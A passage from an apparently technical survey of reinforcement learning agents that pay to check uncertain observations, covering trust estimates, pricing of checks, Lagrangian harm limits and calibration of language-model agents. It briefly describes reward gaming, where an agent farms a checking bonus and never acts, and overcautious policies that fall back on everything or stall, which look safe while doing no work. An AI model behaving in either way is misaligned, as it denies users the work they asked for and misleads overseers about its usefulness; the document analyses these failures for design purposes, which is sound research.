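The Dyna-ATMQ algorithm applies this idea and also measures the first 20 times it tries each action in a known state. These early measurements improve its model, much as random audits provide labels for a trust head. In one test, an action led to a good state 80% of the time and a bad state otherwise, and the agent could measure and try again. Measuring was worthwhile if each measurement reduced the reward by no more than 0.16. When the reduction was 0.10, Dyna-ATMQ measured 1.14 times per episode and earned 0.86, close to the best possible 0.875. Observe-then-Plan no longer measured at that level and earned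 0.81.

On a small Frozen Lake where the agent sometimes slid two squares instead of one, Dyna-ATMQ earned a return of 0.65. A version without extra training on simulated steps earned 0.75, while Observe-then-Plan and AMRL-Q earned about 0.40. When the agent often slid sideways, every method earned almost nothing. Returns also fell quickly on larger grids.

### Measurements that do harm later

The measuring value subtracts a fixed penalty for each measurement and leaves out any effect the measurement has on the world. But a robot that walks to a second gauge uses battery power it may need later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study measurements whose negative effects appear only in later states. They split the benefit of a measurement into an immediate part, which comes from choosing the next action with full knowledge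 and is never negative, and a delayed part, which can be negative.

Their example is HeartSteps, a digital programme that encourages people to be active. Each day, the agent can send a survey that reveals how committed the user is to being active, and can then suggest a walk. Too many messages reduce the user's engagement and make later suggestions less effective. Even when it sends no survey, the agent sees an indirect sign of commitment, such as how often the user exercised unprompted. The researchers built 42 simulated users from data on real participants and ran each method 50 times.

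When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best, and the agent that learned when to send them did almost as well. The researchers also tested two levels of harm, but the paper's text and its description of the panels are inconsistent about which level was weaker. At one level, the agent that never sent surveys did best, although the learning agent's reward was rising faster by the end. At the other, the learning agent did significantly better than the alternatives, provided that the best suggestion depended enough on the user's commitment.

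Dyna-ATMQ generally did worse in these tests. It needs a small set of distinct states and a known penalty for measuring, so the researchers had to group the continuous states and tune the penalty. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) tested it again on HeartSteps and found that it measured about half the time. When the surveys had delayed harmful effects, it often did worse than methods that never measured, especially if the walking suggestions had little benefit. The best method in most of those tests never measured, but it had the advantage of a model that matched the simulator.

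### Rewards the agent cannot always see

In a *monitored MDP*, the agent always sees the state but sees its reward only when something is monitoring it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses the example of a robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In one experiment, it could pay 0.2 at any step to see that step's reward.

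An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero learned to monitor at every step despite the penalty, because watering a dry plant seemed worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. Another agent learned only from the rewards it saw and monitored whenever it watered. A third trained a network to predict rewards from the ones it had seen. It soon stopped monitoring and came close to the best possible return.

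The robot in the plant can't stop checking in the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent needs fewer measurements of a hidden reward as its estimate improves, but may always need to measure a hidden state, because the state keeps changing at random. Watering dry plants is still good after the agent has learned that it is, but a gauge that passed its check last month may have failed since.

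In a further experiment, the monitor covered only half of a room, and the other half contained cacti, which the robot should not water. The robot never saw the penalty for watering them, so it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Similarly, a trust head trained only on checked gauges may give a confident but wrong estimate for a type of gauge that the robot never checks.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced this problem by training 500 reward predictors from different random starting points. Their cautious policy repeatedly draws ten of these predictors and maximizes the average reward under those that predict the least reward for it. With a single predictor, the agent watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode. The cautious policies cut this by about 80%, while watering ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. An engineer could train several trust heads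 and have the robot act on the lowest of their trust estimates. The robot would then check more often where those estimates differed. But the experiment assumes that every reward the agent sees is true, so it doesn't cover a check that gives a false result.

### When an unchecked step gives a suspect reading

In an ACNO-MDP, an agent that doesn't measure receives a blank and knows it. The inspection robot always receives a reading, but it can't tell by looking at the reading whether it is false. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) generalizes ACNO-MDPs by giving each action its own probability of producing an observation. That probability describes whether an observation arrives, not whether it is true, which is what the robot needs to know.

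The plant fits the general POMDP if the state includes the condition of the gauge. The robot always receives a reading that depends on both the pressure and the gauge's condition, and if it checks, it also receives a verdict on the reading. But the guarantee for Observe-then-Plan no longer applies, because it requires the agent to know exactly how its observations relate to the state. The robot has to use the trust head to learn how often each kind of gauge gives a false reading.

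Some experiments give the agent imperfect information even when it doesn't check. The HeartSteps agent, for example, sees the user's unprompted exercise whether or not it sends a survey. When Gao and colleagues made this signal uninformative, the agent that never sent surveys did significantly worse, so even a weak signal can be useful.

Koseoglu, Kunduracioglu and Özçelikkale (2021), in *Learning to Observe with Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent choose how accurate its observations should be and penalized it more for greater accuracy. In one task, a car had to reverse up a hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The agent chose the most accurate observations near the top of the first hill, where it had to decide when to turn round, and the least accurate near its starting point. Its average return was 94, the same as with perfect observations. On Cartpole, its return was 482, compared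 with 494 with perfect observations.

When the agent could only choose between a perfect new observation and its last one, its return on Cartpole was 472. In both cases, the agent chose the amount of noise or knew that it was using an old observation, so it never had to work out whether an observation that looked normal was false.

### The full loop of a trust-based agent

The procedure below combines the trust head with a policy that learns the long-run value of a check. It is an illustration assembled from the methods described so far, and nobody has tested it in this form. A check sets y = 1 if it confirms the reading and y = 0 if it contradicts it. The function `value` estimates the long-run return of each choice.

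```
for each episode:
    history = empty

    for each step:
        read the gauge and add the reading to history
        q = 1 - trust_head(history)
        choice = best of {act, check, fall back} by value(history, q)

        if choice is check:  e = 1
        otherwise:           e = audit rate

        with probability e:
            pay c and receive the verdict y
            save (history, y, e) as a labelled example
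            update q from y and the reliability of the check
            add y to history
            choice = best of {act, fall back} by value(history, q)

        carry out choice and receive the reward
        save the step, with the reward minus any payment for a check

    every few episodes:
        fit trust_head to some of the labelled episodes, with weights 1/e
        recalibrate trust_head on other labelled episodes
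        freeze trust_head and recompute q for the saved steps
        update value from the saved steps
```

In the ten-valve example, the robot starts with a doubt of 0.005. Once it has learned the values, it estimates that opening all the valves without a check will cost 5 and that checking first will cost 1.5, so it checks. If the check confirms the reading, the robot adds this result to its history. Its doubt at the second valve is then close to zero, so it opens the remaining nine without checking again.

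The value function takes the history as well as the doubt because the history shows how many valves are left and whether the likely fault will last. A doubt of 0.005 is worth a check when it comes from a needle that may be stuck and ten valves depend on that needle. The same doubt is not worth a check when it comes from a moment of glare, because the next reading will probably be clear.

The agent trains the head only on verdicts, so it can't avoid the penalty for a check by learning to output a lower doubt. After each change to the head, it recomputes q for the saved steps so that the value function doesn't learn from outdated doubts. The procedure leaves out the random choices an agent needs to discover the value of actions it rarely takes. If the agent sometimes checks at random to explore, e has to include the probability of those checks.

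### A trust head or a recurrent policy

Even without a trust head, an agent can learn when to check. A *recurrent network* has a memory that it updates at every step, and reinforcement learning can train it to choose checks directly from past readings, verdicts and rewards. Its memory may represent the chance that the gauge is faulty, but the network doesn't output that probability, so the engineer can't test or correct it directly.

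A recurrent policy needs no labels and can use any pattern in the history, but learning from rewards alone is slow when errors are rare. In the ten-valve example, 199 checks in 200 confirm the reading, and each seems to waste 1 unit. In the remaining case the gauge is faulty, and the robot loses 1,000 if it doesn't check. Because these losses are so rare and large, the agent would need about 1,600 episodes of each strategy before the average advantage of checking, 3.5, was twice its standard error. The episodes without a check would include about eight faulty gauges, with a total loss of about 8,000.

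A trust head could learn from the same number of checks, which would also find about eight faults. The checks would cost 1,600 and the resulting fallbacks 800. The trust head's estimate would remain valid if the price of a check changed, but the agent would still have to relearn the values of its choices.

The experiments by Nam and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on which approach works better. On the sepsis task, the recurrent network had a return of 0.593, about the same as the 0.602 for the planner that tracked an explicit belief and learned its model as it went. Observe-then-Plan did much better than both, but it also explored differently, so its belief state may not explain the gain.

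Nam and colleagues compared two agents on two tasks with continuous states. Both agents used recurrent networks and an explicit belief. One replaced its whole belief with the true state whenever it chose to observe, while the other had to learn what an observation meant. The agent with the built-in replacement rule reached a better policy in almost half the time. This is evidence for building known facts about the check into the agent, which an engineer could do with or without a separate trust head.

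Before each action, the language-model agents in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* write down which answers they still consider possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The reward compares their next action with that of a teacher that plans ahead using the exact probabilities. Training on this reward changes the written belief as well as the action, whereas it would not change the estimates of a head trained only on labels. The written belief also has no probabilities to calibrate, because it only lists possible answers.

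A fair comparison would train the same recurrent network with and without a trust head, give both versions the same history and number of checks, and repeat the test at several values of the reward penalty for a check. It would report each version's number of accidents and its return after subtracting the penalties, along with the trust head's calibration near the threshold for checking.

### The closest existing systems

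No published study appears to train a calibrated estimate of how far to trust observations together with a check that carries a penalty, and to report results for both. Several systems include some of these components.

Liang and Kawaguchi's controller is the closest in structure. It has separate heads for accepting an answer, falling back and making more attempts. Each head computes a weighted sum of features such as the evaluator's score and the remaining budget, and converts it into a probability of success. The controller subtracts the cost of the next expansion separately. However, it judges a model's answers rather than observations, and the researchers fit the heads in advance on recorded attempts. The heads predict success, not long-run return, so the score omits the cost of any attempts after the next one. In the ten-valve example, it would omit the savings at later valves.

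Wang and colleagues give a rule for buying imperfect checks of stored records, but their theorem takes the doubt as given.

*C-TRAIL* (2026), a system for planning the paths of self-driving cars, trains trust and policy together. Its trust score C<sub>t</sub> concerns the commonsense knowledge that the planner uses. The total loss is a weighted sum of a policy loss and the trust loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trust}} = \mathbb{E}\big[C_t\,\delta_t^2\big]$$

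where δ<sub>t</sub> is the error in the predicted return. High trust makes a large error more costly, so training lowers trust where errors are large. But for any given errors, the loss is lowest when trust is zero everywhere, even where the knowledge is reliable. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward the agent for stating the true probability. An engineer who used such a loss for the gauge would still have to calibrate the result against checked readings.

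*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* reports how well its trust estimate is calibrated and how the estimate affects a policy. The researchers trained robot policies on equal amounts of simulated experience with high, medium or low trust. The policies scored 69.9, 68.3 and 66.7 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 1 over three training runs. The trust estimate therefore helped identify useful training data, but the robot did not use it to decide when to check.

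## Setting the price of protective actions

The thresholds for checking depend on the price c as much as on the robot's doubt. The examples so far set c at 1, but a walk to the second gauge has no obvious price in units of task reward. An engineer has to either choose c or set a limit on checks or harm and let training find a price that meets that limit.

### Real costs and added prices

A check uses time, energy or money. If a walk takes two minutes and an hour of the robot's time is worth 30 units of reward, the walk costs 1 unit. The engineer may set the cost higher because the check interrupts an operator whose time isn't counted in the reward, or to get fewer checks. The engineer may also set it lower, because every check produces a label for the trust head.

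The price in the reward determines what the robot learns, but an engineer should use the real cost to judge the resulting policy. If a walk has a real cost of 1 and the robot was trained with a price of 3, each walk should still count as 1 when comparing policies. An engineer can also easily count a cost twice. If each shift has a fixed length, a robot that walks to the second gauge already has less time to open valves, so charging it for that time as well would discourage useful checks.

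*LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much delay a check adds. Its model decides whether two photographs show the same object, and it can call a specialist image-matching tool before it answers. An answer takes 258 milliseconds on average without the tool and 610 if the model always calls it. The training reward penalizes calls on examples that the untrained model could already answer without the tool, but it does not penalize the delay itself.

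### Sweeping the price

An engineer can measure the effect of the price by training the robot at many prices and comparing the results. For example, suppose that the doubt is 0.005 for 90% of readings, 0.2 for 9% and 0.95 for 1%. The losses are L = 100 and F = 10 as before, and the check is perfect. Before subtracting its price, a check reduces the expected loss by 0.45 when the doubt is 0.005, by 8 when it is 0.2 and by 0.5 when it is 0.95. The table gives the results per 1,000 readings.

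| Price c | Readings the robot checks | Checks | Valves opened on false readings | Valves opened on correct readings | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | All | 1,000 | 0 | 968 | 32 |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | Middle and high doubt | 100 | 4.5 | 968 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 to 8 | Middle doubt | 90 | 4.5 | 967.5 | 28 |
| Above 8 | None | 0 | 4.5 | 895.5 | 100 |

At a price below 0.45, the robot checks every reading and never acts on a false one. Just above 0.45, it stops checking low-doubt readings and acts on a false reading in 0.45% of steps. It makes 900 fewer checks and opens 4.5 more valves on false readings, so preventing each of those errors would have taken 200 checks. Above 8, harm stays the same because the robot leaves valves closed on middle-doubt readings instead of trusting them, but it could have safely opened 72 of those valves.

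If the real cost of a check is 1, the average total cost per reading is 1.32 when the robot checks everything, 0.82 when it checks only the middle group and 1.45 when it never checks. Any price between 0.5 and 8 makes the robot check only the middle group, so the engineer doesn't need to know the real cost precisely. A real trust head's estimates of doubt would be spread over the whole range, so the robot's behaviour would change more gradually with the price.

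A good way to plot a sweep is to put harm on the horizontal axis and task success on the vertical axis, with one point for each price, labeled with its number of checks. In this example, harm is the number of valves opened on false readings, and task success is the number opened on correct ones. Checking everything needs about ten times as many checks as the next point. Without the labels, it would look like the best option because it causes no harm and ties for the highest success.

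For comparison, the plot should also include a policy that always acts, one that always checks and one that always falls back. A policy is on the *frontier* if any policy that beats it on one measure does worse on another. The engineer should calculate each point from episodes kept out of training and show an interval for it, using the bootstrap over whole episodes.

### Limiting the number of checks

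Instead of setting a price, the engineer can limit the number of checks. With a limit of 50 per 1,000 readings, the robot should use them all on the middle group, where each saves 8. It relies on the other 40 readings in that group unchecked, and 32 of them are correct. One more check would save 8, so the limit has the same effect on the middle group as a price of 8. If the real cost of a check is 1, a limit of 500 would have no effect, because the robot would make only 90 checks.

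A limit makes the workload predictable, but the robot has to save checks for later in the shift. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied whether language-model agents can learn to do this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. The limits covered all of an agent's steps, calls to other programs or generated text, not only its checks. Most tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents complete requests by writing code. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining allowance.

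Telling the agent about its limit wasn't enough. With a 36-step limit, the larger untrained model completed 37% of tasks within the limit and the smaller one 19%. The researchers then trained agents with different rules for episodes that went over the limit. The table gives each rule's average shortfall from the best rule at each limit, in percentage points of tasks completed within the limit.

| What happens when the agent exceeds its limit | Average shortfall |
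|---|---|
| A learned penalty, plus one that grows with the excess | 2.92 |
| No reward, even if the task succeeds | 3.33 |
| A reward of −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| A learned penalty only | 7.46 |
| Training stops the episode at the limit | 7.56 |

The fixed reward of −1 generally kept the most episodes within their limits but led to fewer successes. Under this rule, failing within the limit earns a better reward than succeeding just outside it, and Lamb and colleagues suggest this makes the agent hesitate near the limit. All the methods used the same random seed, so the small gap between the first two rules may not be repeatable.

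Each limit had its own learned penalty. With a single penalty, an agent could exceed the tight limits and make up for it by staying well under the generous ones. Agents also adapted to what was limited. When they had only ten steps, agents trained under three of the rules made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. A robot with a limit on walks might similarly learn to read several gauges on each walk.

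An experiment in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a language model a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions and varies the price of a web search from nothing to $10,000. At $20 or less, the model can afford to search for every question, so the budget has no effect. The prompt doesn't give a value for a correct answer, so the model can ration its searches but can't calculate whether a search is worth its price.

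### Limiting harm with a multiplier

The engineer can also set a limit on harm and let training find the penalty that enforces it. This is useful when nobody can say what an accident costs but the plant has a rule about how often one may happen. The formal model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximizes its expected return J while keeping its expected harm J<sub>C</sub> at or below a limit d. The usual method gives the agent the objective

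$$J-\lambda\,(J_C-d)$$

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the penalty for each unit of harm. If harm is the number of valves opened on false readings, λ takes the place of L. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the limit. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of episodes and measure its harm.
2. Subtract the limit from the measured harm.
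3. Multiply the difference by a step size K and add the result to λ. If λ would become negative, set it to zero.
4. Update the policy to maximize the reward minus λ times the harm.

The third step is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+K(J_C-d)\big)$$

Suppose the plant allows the robot two valve openings on false readings per 1,000, and K is 8. A check costs 1, a fallback costs 10, and the mix of readings is the same as in the price sweep. In the table, the robot finds the best policy for each λ before the next update, which is a simplification.

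| Update | λ | What the robot does | Harm per 1,000 readings | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Opens every valve | 32 | 0 + 8 × 30 = 240 |
| 2 | 240 | Checks low and middle doubt, falls back on the rest | 0 | 240 − 8 × 2 = 224 |
| 3 | 224 | The same | 0 | 224 − 8 × 2 = 208 |
| 4 | 208 | Stops checking low doubt | 4.5 | 208 + 8 × 2.5 = 228 |

The robot checks low-doubt readings only when the multiplier λ is above 210. λ therefore keeps crossing 210, and harm keeps switching between 0 and 4.5. Harm averages 2 over many updates, but no single policy in the sequence has a harm of 2. To achieve that with one policy, the robot would have to check a random 56% of the low-doubt readings.

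The first policy in the table is also dangerous, because λ starts at zero. With K = 0.8 instead of 8, the first update would raise λ only to 24, and the robot would exceed the limit for more than 90 further updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in general, a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, while one that reacts too strongly makes the agent overcautious.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain these swings with control theory. The standard update adds up past violations, so λ continues to rise while harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling. By the time harm reaches the limit, λ is too high. Their method replaces the update with

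$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest rise in harm, or zero if harm fell. The first term reacts at once to a violation, and the last reacts to rising harm before the harm reaches the limit. Setting K<sub>P</sub> and K<sub>D</sub> to zero gives the standard method.

The researchers trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the standard update, harm oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Adding the first term removed most of the oscillations and kept returns high. A much larger K<sub>I</sub> also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns were lower.

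*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and shows that the two earlier updates can be written as special cases of this controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends the approach, using a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to the paper, such networks make the swings worse because they can penalize safe states near hazards and lose penalties that still apply.

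A learned multiplier saves the engineer from searching for a fixed one, whose best value depends on the task and the scale of the reward. If the engineer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best multiplier also grows tenfold. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), small fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 left many violations, and a learned multiplier led to the fewest violations of the settings compared.

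*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for picking a fixed multiplier from a sweep. The researchers tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. They found the largest value at which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalized return and discarded all values above it. This cut-off was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in two others. They then excluded any remaining value whose return was clearly below the unpenalized return, and chose the one with the fewest violations from those left. This last exclusion is less strict when results are noisy, because a drop in return has to be larger to be clear.

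Enforcing a limit on harm also requires measuring harm. A simulator can record which readings were false, but in the plant the engineer has to estimate the number from audits and accidents, and chance variation in that estimate changes the multiplier. Even if the engineer could label every reading, a robot with a true harm rate of 2 per 1,000 would show no harm in about 14% of batches of 1,000.

The limit applies only to the average. If the plant allowed 23 false openings per 1,000, the robot could open all the middle-doubt valves without checking, even though one in five of those readings is false. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, argue that limits on expected harm are often inappropriate where safety is critical. Their alternative is a *shield*, which hands control to a cautious backup policy when the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action is too high. To keep the total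 risk of an episode with T steps below ε, the shield can use a threshold of ε/T per step. A 1% limit over 50 valves would allow a risk of 0.02% per valve. The guarantee depends on correct risk estimates, so an overconfident trust head would make the shield unreliable too.

### Measuring harm, success and checks together

Wang and colleagues measured all three outcomes for a gate that decides whether an agent may act on a stored record. They used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools such as messages and phone settings. An agent stored facts in one session and later acted on them. In some cases, the researchers secretly changed the simulated world before it did. They ran 640 test cases three times each, with different random results from the checks.

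| Policy | Average cost of checks | Cases where the agent acted with approval | Task success | Harm counted against the gate | End-to-end harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 100% | 68.23% | 66.67% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 23.67% | 28.02% |
| Static policy with the same inputs | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 0% | 6.82% |
| Adaptive gate | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 0% | 7.03% |

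The adaptive gate cost 38.3% less than checking everything, with a quarter of the end-to-end harm and almost the same task success. Checking everything still led to harm, probably because some facts couldn't be checked and some checks gave wrong results.

Measuring only task success would miss most of the harm. The policy that always acted succeeded in 68% of cases and did harm in 69%, so at least 37% of cases counted as both successful and harmful. The adaptive gate's success rate was also much higher than its rate of approved actions, because a case could succeed without any action that needed approval.

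The two measures of harm differ because they count different errors. The gate's measure leaves out 40 of the 640 cases (6.25%), in which the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the request from the start. The end-to-end measure includes these and any later planning mistakes. If an operator asks for valve 7 and the robot opens valve 9, a perfect check of the gauge on valve 9 won't prevent the error. Even if all 40 excluded cases did harm, they would account for only 6.25 of the 7.03 percentage points, so the other cases must have caused some of it. The gate had no errors in 600 distinct cases, but its true error rate could still be about 0.5%.

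Wang and colleagues tested the gate by changing only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the evidence the same. The gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases it never approved a harmful action, while a version that ignored the loss approved harmful actions 64.2% of the time.

The results were weaker on AppWorld, where the researchers transferred only the core of the gate. Checking everything cut task success from 35.5% to 11%. The adaptive gate achieved 28% success, but harm that counted against it still occurred in 7.89% of cases. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

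*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* measured how much checks add to a calibrated confidence score. The researchers collected actions by language-model agents that were harmful when nothing stopped them, such as unsafe advice on drug doses and false statements. They then added a gate that could block each action, warn about it or let it proceed. When the gate used only the agent's confidence, calibrated by isotonic regression, the number of harmful actions fell slightly. When it also checked citations, the age of the information and safety rules, harm fell to about 10–13% of the original level. These checks typically took less than 200 milliseconds.

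Correcting confidence had little effect, probably because isotonic regression can't separate dangerous advice from good advice when the agent gives both with equal confidence. But the researchers didn't report results for the runtime checks alone, so it is unclear whether calibrated confidence added anything to them. And because the test set contained only harmful actions, a gate that blocked everything would have scored best. The paper reports high task completion but gives no figure for this comparison.

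### How a badly set price shows up

The table gives the results per 1,000 readings for some ways in which training can go wrong, using the readings from the price sweep.

| Behaviour | Checks | Valves opened on false readings | Valves opened on correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the middle group, as it should | 90 | 4.5 | 967.5 |
| Never checks and trusts every reading | 0 | 32 | 968 |
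| Never checks and falls back when in doubt | 0 | 4.5 | 895.5 |
| Checks to collect a bonus | 1,000 or more | 0 | Up to 968 |
| Falls back on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot may never check because the price is too high or because it learned the wrong value for a check, as AMRL-Q did. The engineer can tell which by retraining the robot with a price of zero. If it still doesn't check readings with a doubt of 0.2, the price isn't the cause.

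Some designers give the agent a bonus for checking so that it doesn't stop checking early in training. If walking to check a reading carries a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, the robot gains 0.5 from every walk, even when it already trusts the reading. If nothing prevents repeated checks, it can keep walking and never open a valve. Designers can recognize this failure when the robot checks trusted readings as often as doubtful ones, or rechecks a reading after a clear result.

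Guo and colleagues designed their reward to prevent this. Before training, they tested the model on each example with and without the image-matching tool. The reward favours calling the tool on examples the model got right only with the tool, and penalizes calling it on examples the model got right without it. The reward also caps the total bonus for tool use and correct formatting when the final answer is wrong, so the model can't make up for wrong answers by calling the tool.

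The trained model called the tool on 12.13% of examples and answered 80.7% correctly, compared with 75.8% for a model trained without the tool. An answer took 337 milliseconds on average. When the researchers left out the labels showing where the tool helped, the model called it on 30.68% of examples but answered only 79.4% correctly.

The trained model also called the tool more often on difficult examples. On questions about a single pair of images, it called the tool for 11.27% of the examples that an untrained baseline got wrong and 6.81% of those the baseline got right. It still skipped the tool on almost nine in ten of the difficult pairs. On two of the six data sources, it was less accurate than the untrained model (74.5% against 82.9%, and 79.6% against 84.3%).

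Checks can also do harm by causing delay, even at a reasonable price. *Trust Between AI Agents* describes a game in which four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password, and each knows one part. An agent can pay one coin to check another part, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, a random agent dies. The agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

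With a partner that was always right, four of the six models checked about 60–85% less often than they did without memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash only dropped from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. The table compares it with GPT-5.1, the best performer, in games where the partner had sometimes been wrong.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per game | 1.87 | 5.61 |
| Agents that survived | 84.4% | 43.8% |
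| Share of deaths because nobody volunteered | 68% | 99% |
| Share of deaths from a wrong password | 32% | 1% |

Wrong passwords killed about 5% of agents with GPT-5.1 and 0.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while indecision killed about 11% and 56%, respectively. A check therefore cost a coin and also put the agents' lives at risk in each round without a volunteer. The two models may differ in other ways that affect survival, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra checks caused the deaths. Still, an engineer who measured only wrong passwords would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Flash was safer, even though more agents died with it.

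An agent that always falls back looks even safer, and it uses no checks. When Wang and colleagues varied the gate's safety limit, measured harm stayed at zero at all the stricter limits, while the share of cases in which the agent acted with approval ranged from 0% to 46.5%. In another test, they stopped the gate from looking two checks ahead. The average cost of checks fell from 1.213 to 0.059 and harm remained at zero, but the agent acted in only 5.31% of cases, down from 31.25%, and carried out only 17% of the safe actions, down from 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore report the share of approved actions next to every measure of harm.

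## What trials with language-model agents show

A language-model agent receives most of its observations as text, such as search results, program output, or passages from a document store. Any of these can be false. For example, a web page may be out of date, or a program may return an old value. To check the text, the agent might look for a second source, or a coding agent might run a function to see whether it behaves as the manual describes. If two news sites reprint the same press release, reading the second adds little evidence. The usual fallbacks are asking the user and declining the task.

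Suppose a user asks when a museum closes, and the agent finds a page that gives 6 p.m. *Trust in the evidence* is the probability that the page is right. *Confidence in the answer* is the probability that the agent's reply is right. *Confidence in the action* is the probability that replying now, instead of searching again or asking the user, is the right step. The first two are equal if the agent copies the page, but a reply from memory can be right even when the page is wrong. Only trust in the evidence matches the robot's trust estimate, and most trials measure something else.

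### Whether reinforcement learning damages calibration

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, studied confidence in an action. Their main test, When2Call, gives a model a request and a set of tools. The model can answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that it can't help. The researchers measured its uncertainty by *perplexity*, which depends on the probability p<sub>j</sub> that the model gave to each of the n tokens (pieces of text) in its response:

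$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_j\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. If it assigned every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Thinking tended to have lower perplexity when its decision was right. The perplexity distributions for right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.50%, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct decisions using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. This training raised the overlap to 70.21%. The paper's introduction describes both figures as the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty, but its formula gives the overlap.

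If the two distributions have equal weight, a rule that judged decisions by perplexity alone would get at least 26% wrong before training and at least 41% wrong after, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model had lost resolution, which recalibration can't restore.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that the overconfidence was already there before training. They measured confidence in an answer by the probability of the token that states the final decision. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 multiple-choice questions or 500 content-moderation examples, and compared GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model directly on the correct labels. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the commonsense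 questions in CommonsenseQA. The last column gives results with the researchers' correction to GRPO.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | Corrected GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 | 73.7%, 0.160 |
| 4 billion | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 79.2%, 0.129 |
| 8 billion | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |

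GRPO reduced the ECE slightly, but mostly because the models made fewer mistakes. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. The smallest model was wrong on 32.5% of questions before GRPO and 26.3% after it, and both times its ECE was only slightly below its error rate.

To find out why GRPO did not correct the overconfidence, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each training question from the untrained models. In between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, the models assigned the decision token a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, and hardly any of these were less confident.

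In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different example that led to the opposite decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases and still assigned the decision token a probability close to 1. That probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a decision rather than how likely the decision is to be right. The same problem could affect an agent that reasons about a web page and then writes "reliable", which would make the probability of that word a poor estimate of how far to trust the page.

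The two studies are consistent with each other. The model in the tool-calling study had a useful signal that training weakened, while the decision tokens in the Amazon study carried little information to begin with. Both studies trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the effects could differ in much larger models.

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's predictions of its own success became more reliable during ordinary training. The model predicted whether each attempt had succeeded before seeing the result, so this again measures confidence in an action. On science questions, 75.3% of the attempts it predicted had succeeded were failures during the first five training steps, compared with 34.2% during the last five. Better performance could explain much of this drop, because even a model that always predicted success would be wrong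 less often as it improved.

### Three corrections to the training

Zhou and colleagues' correction, TRUST, changes the reward for tool-calling decisions. It calculates the margin m, which is the average perplexity of wrong responses minus that of right ones, and converts it into a coefficient:

$$c(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/0.1}}$$

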